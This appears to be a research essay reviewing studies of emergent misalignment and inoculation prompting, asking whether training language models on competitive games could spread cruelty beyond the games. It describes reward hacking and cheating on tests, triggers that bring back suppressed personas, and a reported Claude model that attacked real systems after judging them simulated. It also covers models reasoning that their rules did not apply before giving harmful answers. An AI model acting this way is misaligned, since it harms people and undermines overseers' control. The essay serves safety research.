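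If the same is true of games, what a model has read about winners could affect what it learns from winning. Stories in which ruthless players enjoy humiliating their rivals might make competitive training more dangerous. A few documents about good sportsmanship might not undo that effect, even if the model learned to praise sportsmanship.

#### Other causes of the same behaviour

Some of the apparent change in character may be an artefact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice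 could misalign the model again. Training on games can also change the length of a model's answers, so a fair test of its character would need to control for length.

Models might also forget some of their safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers people had written for a public website. Training on the most unpopular answers caused more broad misalignment, but training on the most popular ones caused some too. Popular chemistry answers presumably don't reveal a malicious author. If a model became harsher after playing thousands of games, forgetting might be partly responsible, which is another reason to compare it with a copy trained on puzzles.

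Forgetting safety training can't explain everything, however. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that had never had any, and insecure code made it much more misaligned than secure code did. The model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task. This sometimes made it hard to tell a malicious answer from the insecure code the model had learned to write.

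### Why the general lesson can be easier

Training a model on bad financial advice could teach it to misbehave in general or only when giving financial advice. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that the general solution is easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as showing that the general solution is more efficient and more stable, which roughly means that it fits the training data with a smaller change to the network and that small disturbances to the network degrade it less. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution consistently fits the narrow training data better.

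Training a network to give bad financial advice could make it give harmful advice on other subjects too, even though the data show only the financial kind. Suppose the network already has a feature for giving harmful advice on any subject. Strengthening that feature is enough to produce bad financial advice. To keep the harm within finance, the network would also have to suppress the feature when the subject is cooking, medicine or travel. If all the training examples are about finance, nothing rewards that suppression.

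Zhang and colleagues changed how the learning rate rose and fell while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, to see whether it could learn the advice with less misbehavior on other questions. None of the schedules they tried produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. In general, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the more it misbehaved on other questions. They tried only a limited range of schedules, so it may still be possible to train a model that learns the advice without misbehaving elsewhere.

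A model trained on games might learn "make others lose" more easily than "make others lose, but only in games". Yet a language model probably also has a concept of playing chess well, and strengthening that concept would produce the winning moves without having to suppress cruelty elsewhere. Whether the general lesson is easier to learn depends on which concepts the model already has and how well they predict the rewarded moves. Yudelson and Ivanov's models seem to have learned "pass the tests" more easily than "be a bad character".

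Mixing good examples into the training data reduces misalignment but doesn't always prevent it. Wang and colleagues found that models became mildly misaligned when 25% of their health examples contained bad advice and the other 75% were correct. With code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared. A developer therefore can't assume that a majority of harmless tasks will cancel out the harmful ones.

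### Good conduct spreads too

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether reward could spread good behaviour in the same way. They wrote realistic conversations covering fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and willingness to accept correction. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was ordinary training. They gave a comparison model only ordinary training, using the same amount of computing power.

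The model rewarded for good traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the differences were clear improvements and three were clear declines. In a narrower version, where all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat rose from 13.6% to 40%. However, its improvement on a test based on Betley and colleagues' questions was small enough to be due to chance.

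A further comparison shows that the reward mattered, not just the subject of the conversations. The team gave another model the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. That model didn't clearly improve on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. Some of the gain came with more caution, since refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions that neither model refused.

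This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a broad trait, but games are a less direct way to teach one. Jagadeesh and colleagues' graders rewarded honesty or fairness in many different conversations. A game's score only records who won, so a model could earn the same reward through cruelty, ambition or skill.

Good traits may also offer some protection against later harmful training. The team then trained models to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the score of the model with added good-trait training fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. That comparison can't separate the effect of the good traits from that of long reinforcement learning in general. If the traits were responsible, it would make sense to teach them before any competitive games in which the model is rewarded for an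 opponent's loss.

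## How context cues and permission limit what spreads

The rules of chess allow a player to take pieces, and the opponent expects it. Many of the models that learned broad misconduct had no such permission when they gave bad advice or insecure code to people who wanted honest help. If a model learns that attacks are acceptable only where the rules allow them, competitive training might not change how it behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that permission to cheat stopped wider misconduct, which supports this. But permission had little effect in some other experiments, and where it worked, the bad conduct often returned when prompts used similar wording.

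### Asking for the misconduct

The method MacDiarmid and colleagues used is inoculation prompting. It is meant for training that teaches a model something useful together with something unwanted, and it has four steps:

1. The developer writes an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour.
2. The developer adds it to the training prompts.
3. Training then goes ahead as usual.
4. The developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

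Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They then used three sets of training examples that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misconduct with all three. When tested without that instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The equivalent in a game would be a model that plays ruthlessly but treats people well elsewhere.

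Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The toy model of competitive games shows how this could work. When the model started with a 1% chance of choosing harm, training on one game raised its chance of harm in a new game to 30%. The log-odds had to rise by 7.54, and half of that increase went into the shared weight. Suppose instead that the model reads rules that allow attacks, and so attacks 90% of the time from the start. The log-odds then have to rise by only 0.75 to reach the same final rate of 95%, and the chance of harm in a new game rises from 1% to 1.4%. After four such games it would be 1.8%, compared with 81% without the rules.

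Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this explanation. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, no instruction made the original model cheat on programming tasks, yet the instructions still reduced cheating after training. How strongly an instruction draws out the behaviour before training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

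The meaning of the permission seems to matter, at least when models learn by imitation. When Tan and colleagues used a very similar prompt that didn't mention the flaws in the code, it gave no protection. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones. These results suggest that a model doesn't simply tie what it learns to any fixed wording that appears throughout training. If it did, a game's format could keep the behaviour from spreading even if the rules said nothing about harm.

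### Where permission did little

Results are less consistent for reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for reward hacking, two small Qwen models cheated almost every time with the inoculating instruction and almost never without it. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on 79% of programming problems, and inoculation gave only modest protection, which varied a lot between runs.

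Those experiments measured whether the cheating itself persisted. Whether wider misconduct appears matters more for our question, and the results on that also conflict. Jose and Stastny found that permission to cheat prevented it, but Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit. Their models had the highest average rate of misconduct under the prompt that asked them to cheat, though the team agreed with a commenter that the rates were too low and uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

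Small changes in an instruction's wording can also greatly change how well it works. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it praised users for correct answers to maths problems, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but it was much less effective when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond". In preliminary experiments, inoculation seemed to weaken as training went on, which is a concern for games because models may play them for a long time.

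A general belief that cheating is acceptable may not be enough to keep misconduct from spreading. When Jose and Stastny taught models this belief in advance, it backfired. Models that had read documents in favour of cheating ended with misconduct scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen neither the documents nor a permissive prompt. Permitting cheating in the prompt still helped models that had read the documents, though one version of the permission was unreliable.

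Earlier training can still give a short cue its meaning. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with "You are Bob" in the prompt. This limited the spread of Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The same method worked less well with Alice, who spoke in capitals. The name of a familiar game might therefore imply permission to bluff or attack, even if the prompt doesn't state the rules. But the name would have to appear during play, since knowing that games are harmless may not by itself affect what the model learns from them.

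### When the wording returns

Inoculation can leave a model that still misbehaves in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested the models trained to write insecure code for users who wanted it for teaching. These models had seemed safe in the original tests. When the new questions mentioned preparing a class, the GPT-4.1 version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none.

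A role-play instruction had a stronger effect. The team trained GPT-4.1 on harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography. The model then called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the answer format from training. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in most runs, but the rate was close to 100% when the instruction was used again after training. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in some models.

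One of the team's experiments especially resembles the permission a game gives. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction to do so "as if playing a game" and to answer other questions accurately. When they gave the model the same instruction again, 18.4% of its answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to trivia were misaligned. Framing the wrong answers as play and limiting them to trivia didn't fully stop misalignment from spreading to other questions.

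Training on written reasoning as well as answers reduced this rate to 3.1%. The reasoning may help because it gives the model an innocent explanation for each wrong answer. But the rate also fell to 6.3% when the team removed the reasoning but kept the markers around it, so the format may account for much of the improvement. A model that reasons "the rules allow a bluff here" before it bluffs might learn less malice from the game.

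Telling a model "this is not a game" may not keep game behaviour out. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating a cue often still brought back misconduct, though the strength of the effect varied widely. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced internal activity closer to that of the training context. An auction or a price war might therefore be riskier than a request for a recipe, and developers could measure this similarity to predict which prompts are risky before using a model in such settings.

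When the misconduct returns, it extends to subjects unrelated to the training task. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same harmful advice, extreme views and deception as in models without inoculation. If a game had taught a model broader malice, a competitive cue in an office could therefore bring out that malice as well as game tactics.

#### A cue that users can't type

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English instruction with a new token (a unit of text) added to the model's vocabulary. They taught the model what the token meant, used it as the label during training, and removed it before deployment. Typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in the main tests when models were trained with ordinary labels, but at most 8% when they were trained with the new token. For one Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, the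 rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

However, the misconduct was still there. Attackers with access to the weights could find strings that brought back much of it in Gemma and about half as much in OLMo, but they found none that worked on Qwen. The method also failed on flattery and harassment, and harassment is more like hurting an opponent than bad sports advice is.

Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could also mark every training game with a private token. But games contain other cues, such as opponents, scores and turns, which also appear outside training, where the developer can't remove them. If the model tied its aggression to those cues, deleting the token wouldn't prevent it.

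### What the rules of a game would have to do

The rules can work like an inoculation prompt only if the model interprets them as permission while it plays. The small networks in Gathering could not do this. They had no concept of harm as usually wrong, so the rules could not serve as an exception. A language model can read that captures are legal and connect this with its knowledge of games.

The permission also has to cover the behaviour that training rewards. The rules of Werewolves allow false accusations, but a model might learn to win by insulting other players until they stop arguing, or by exploiting a bug in the vote-counting program. If the rules don't permit that behaviour, rewarding it could still strengthen a broader tendency to bully or cheat.

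How much harmful behavior spreads also depends on how much training has to change the model. If the model already attacks opponents once it has read the rules, training mostly has to make its attacks more effective. Training a reluctant model means overcoming its reluctance, and some of that change may apply outside the game. Developers could easily check how reluctant a model is by measuring how often it makes harmful moves before training, with and without the rules in the prompt.

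Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well for behaviour that a model already associates strongly with bad character. If so, it would work well for chess, where capturing a piece doesn't suggest bad character, and less well for framing an innocent player or humiliating a beaten one. The kind of permission may matter too. The prompt "You are a cruel player who loves to see others suffer" might inoculate a model against cruelty, but it would also teach the model a cruel character that similar wording could bring back. The prompt "Both players have agreed to these rules" gives a reason for the move without mentioning cruelty.

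In these experiments the permission came from the developer or user, whereas in a game it also comes from the person who gets hurt. Researchers could test whether this consent matters by training three copies of a model on the same game. The prompts would state that the opponent agreed to play for the first copy, leave out consent for the second, and state that the opponent was forced to play for the third. All three copies would then play the money-burning game with a stranger. If only the third copy paid more to hurt the stranger after training, then consent, and not just the game's format, would be limiting the spread of harmful behavior.

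### Rewarding harm in only one style

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether reinforcement learning can confine harmful behaviour to one context. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten in a particular style, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain language. On new requests in the rewarded style, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The share rose somewhat for one similar style, but barely for two other variations or for plain requests.

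This is good evidence that harmful behavior can stay tied to a cue, but the penalty probably explains much of the result. Each request appeared in both forms, so the model had to learn that the reward for answering depended on the style. The original model also refused the plain requests in the test, so the penalty only had to preserve that behavior.

Purely competitive training has no such penalty. If agent A gains apples whenever it freezes B, nothing in training makes A check whether a match is in progress. To copy Khursheed and colleagues' method, a developer would train A in pairs of otherwise identical fields, one with a "match" sign and one without. A would gain apples for freezing B in the field with the sign and lose apples for doing it in the other. In the toy model, cooperative games offset harmful ones in much the same way, but matched pairs should teach the distinction more precisely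 because only the sign differs.

Even with the penalty, the training made every model take more harmful actions on a separate test in which it worked as an agent with some independence. The models still gave almost no malicious answers to general questions, so a developer who tested only with those questions would have missed the change.

#### Without a penalty

Ordinary training data can also confine misconduct, though less reliably. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when they told it to format its answers like code. When they trained the model first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate with the code format was only about 0.4%.

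Developers who mix games with everyday tasks might similarly get a model that behaves well in chat but badly in anything that looks like a contest. So they should also test the model in competitive settings where the rules don't allow harm, such as a negotiation with a supplier who has asked for fair terms.

#### Arguing that the rules don't apply

Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. These versions were slower to learn to give harmful answers. After 60 steps they gave them to 60% of requests in the rewarded style, but by 120 steps they had nearly caught up with the ordinary model. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed this further, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. A version trained without the rule against harm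 was about as slow to learn as the others, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

The constitution did change how the models reasoned. They argued that their rules didn't cover the request before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Reminding them of the constitution didn't bring harmful answers back down close to the original rate.

A model with a rule against harming people could similarly learn to argue that the rule doesn't apply in games. It would be right about taking a bishop in chess. But if training rewards this reasoning every time, the model may start to conclude too easily elsewhere that a rule doesn't apply.

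### Small changes and broad effects

Some researchers have found that reinforcement learning changes models less than imitation does, which might seem to support the context reply. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of what the model could already do. They explain this with KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's probabilities have moved from their original values. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts tends to find a solution with a small divergence on the new task.

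A small divergence on the task doesn't rule out large changes elsewhere. Suppose a model attacks 10% of the time before training and 95% of the time in the game afterwards. The divergence in the game is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 2.0.

The divergence in the game is 2.0 whether the model still attacks 10% of the time in the office or now attacks 95% of the time there too, so preferring a small divergence in the game doesn't favor either model.

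We still have some reason to expect less spread from reinforcement learning, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model's divergence on the new task predicted how much it forgot of its earlier abilities. This fits Yudelson and Ivanov's finding that imitating bad examples caused broad misalignment, while learning to cheat through reward did not. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar without reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the original instruction later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the answers came from another model. But a model can become crueller without forgetting any chemistry, so tests of forgetting are weak evidence about motives.

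*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* also reports that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, across seven training methods and ten models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, that is between 350 million and 2.1 billion. The changes were spread over nearly all the model's weight matrices, and in almost every matrix they were nearly full-rank, so they could affect almost any pattern of input.

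The number of parameters that training changes is a poor guide to how far behaviour spreads. The toy model with four games has five weights, one for each game and one shared. Changing only the shared weight would alter 20% of the parameters and make the model equally harmful in every new game, while changing only the four game weights would alter 80% and spread no harm to new games. Jose and Stastny produced broad misconduct by training only small adapters, which are sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

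### Mistaking the real world for a game

If a model learns to harm others only in games, its safety depends on recognising when it is in one. Khursheed and colleagues mention a recent incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems on the grounds that they were simulated. A model could do this by applying a sensible rule about simulations to the wrong situation, without any general wish to do harm.

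Mistaking real situations for games can matter even if it happens rarely. Suppose a model attacks 95% of the time in games and 1% of the time elsewhere, and it mistakes 2% of real negotiations for games. It will then attack in about 2.9% of real negotiations (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 95%), nearly three times as often as it would without the mistakes. Realistic training games, such as simulated companies with emails and bank accounts, could make these mistakes more common. People could also deliberately cause them by telling the model that a real target is part of an exercise.

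A careful agent would allow for the chance that what looks like a game is real. Suppose an attack gains 2 points in a game but does damage worth 200 points if the situation is real. The attack is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99% sure it is in a game. Competitive training doesn't teach this caution, because every situation in it is a game and hesitating only loses points. Developers could add cases where the model can't easily tell whether it is in a game, and penalise attacks whenever the other side turns out not to have agreed to play.
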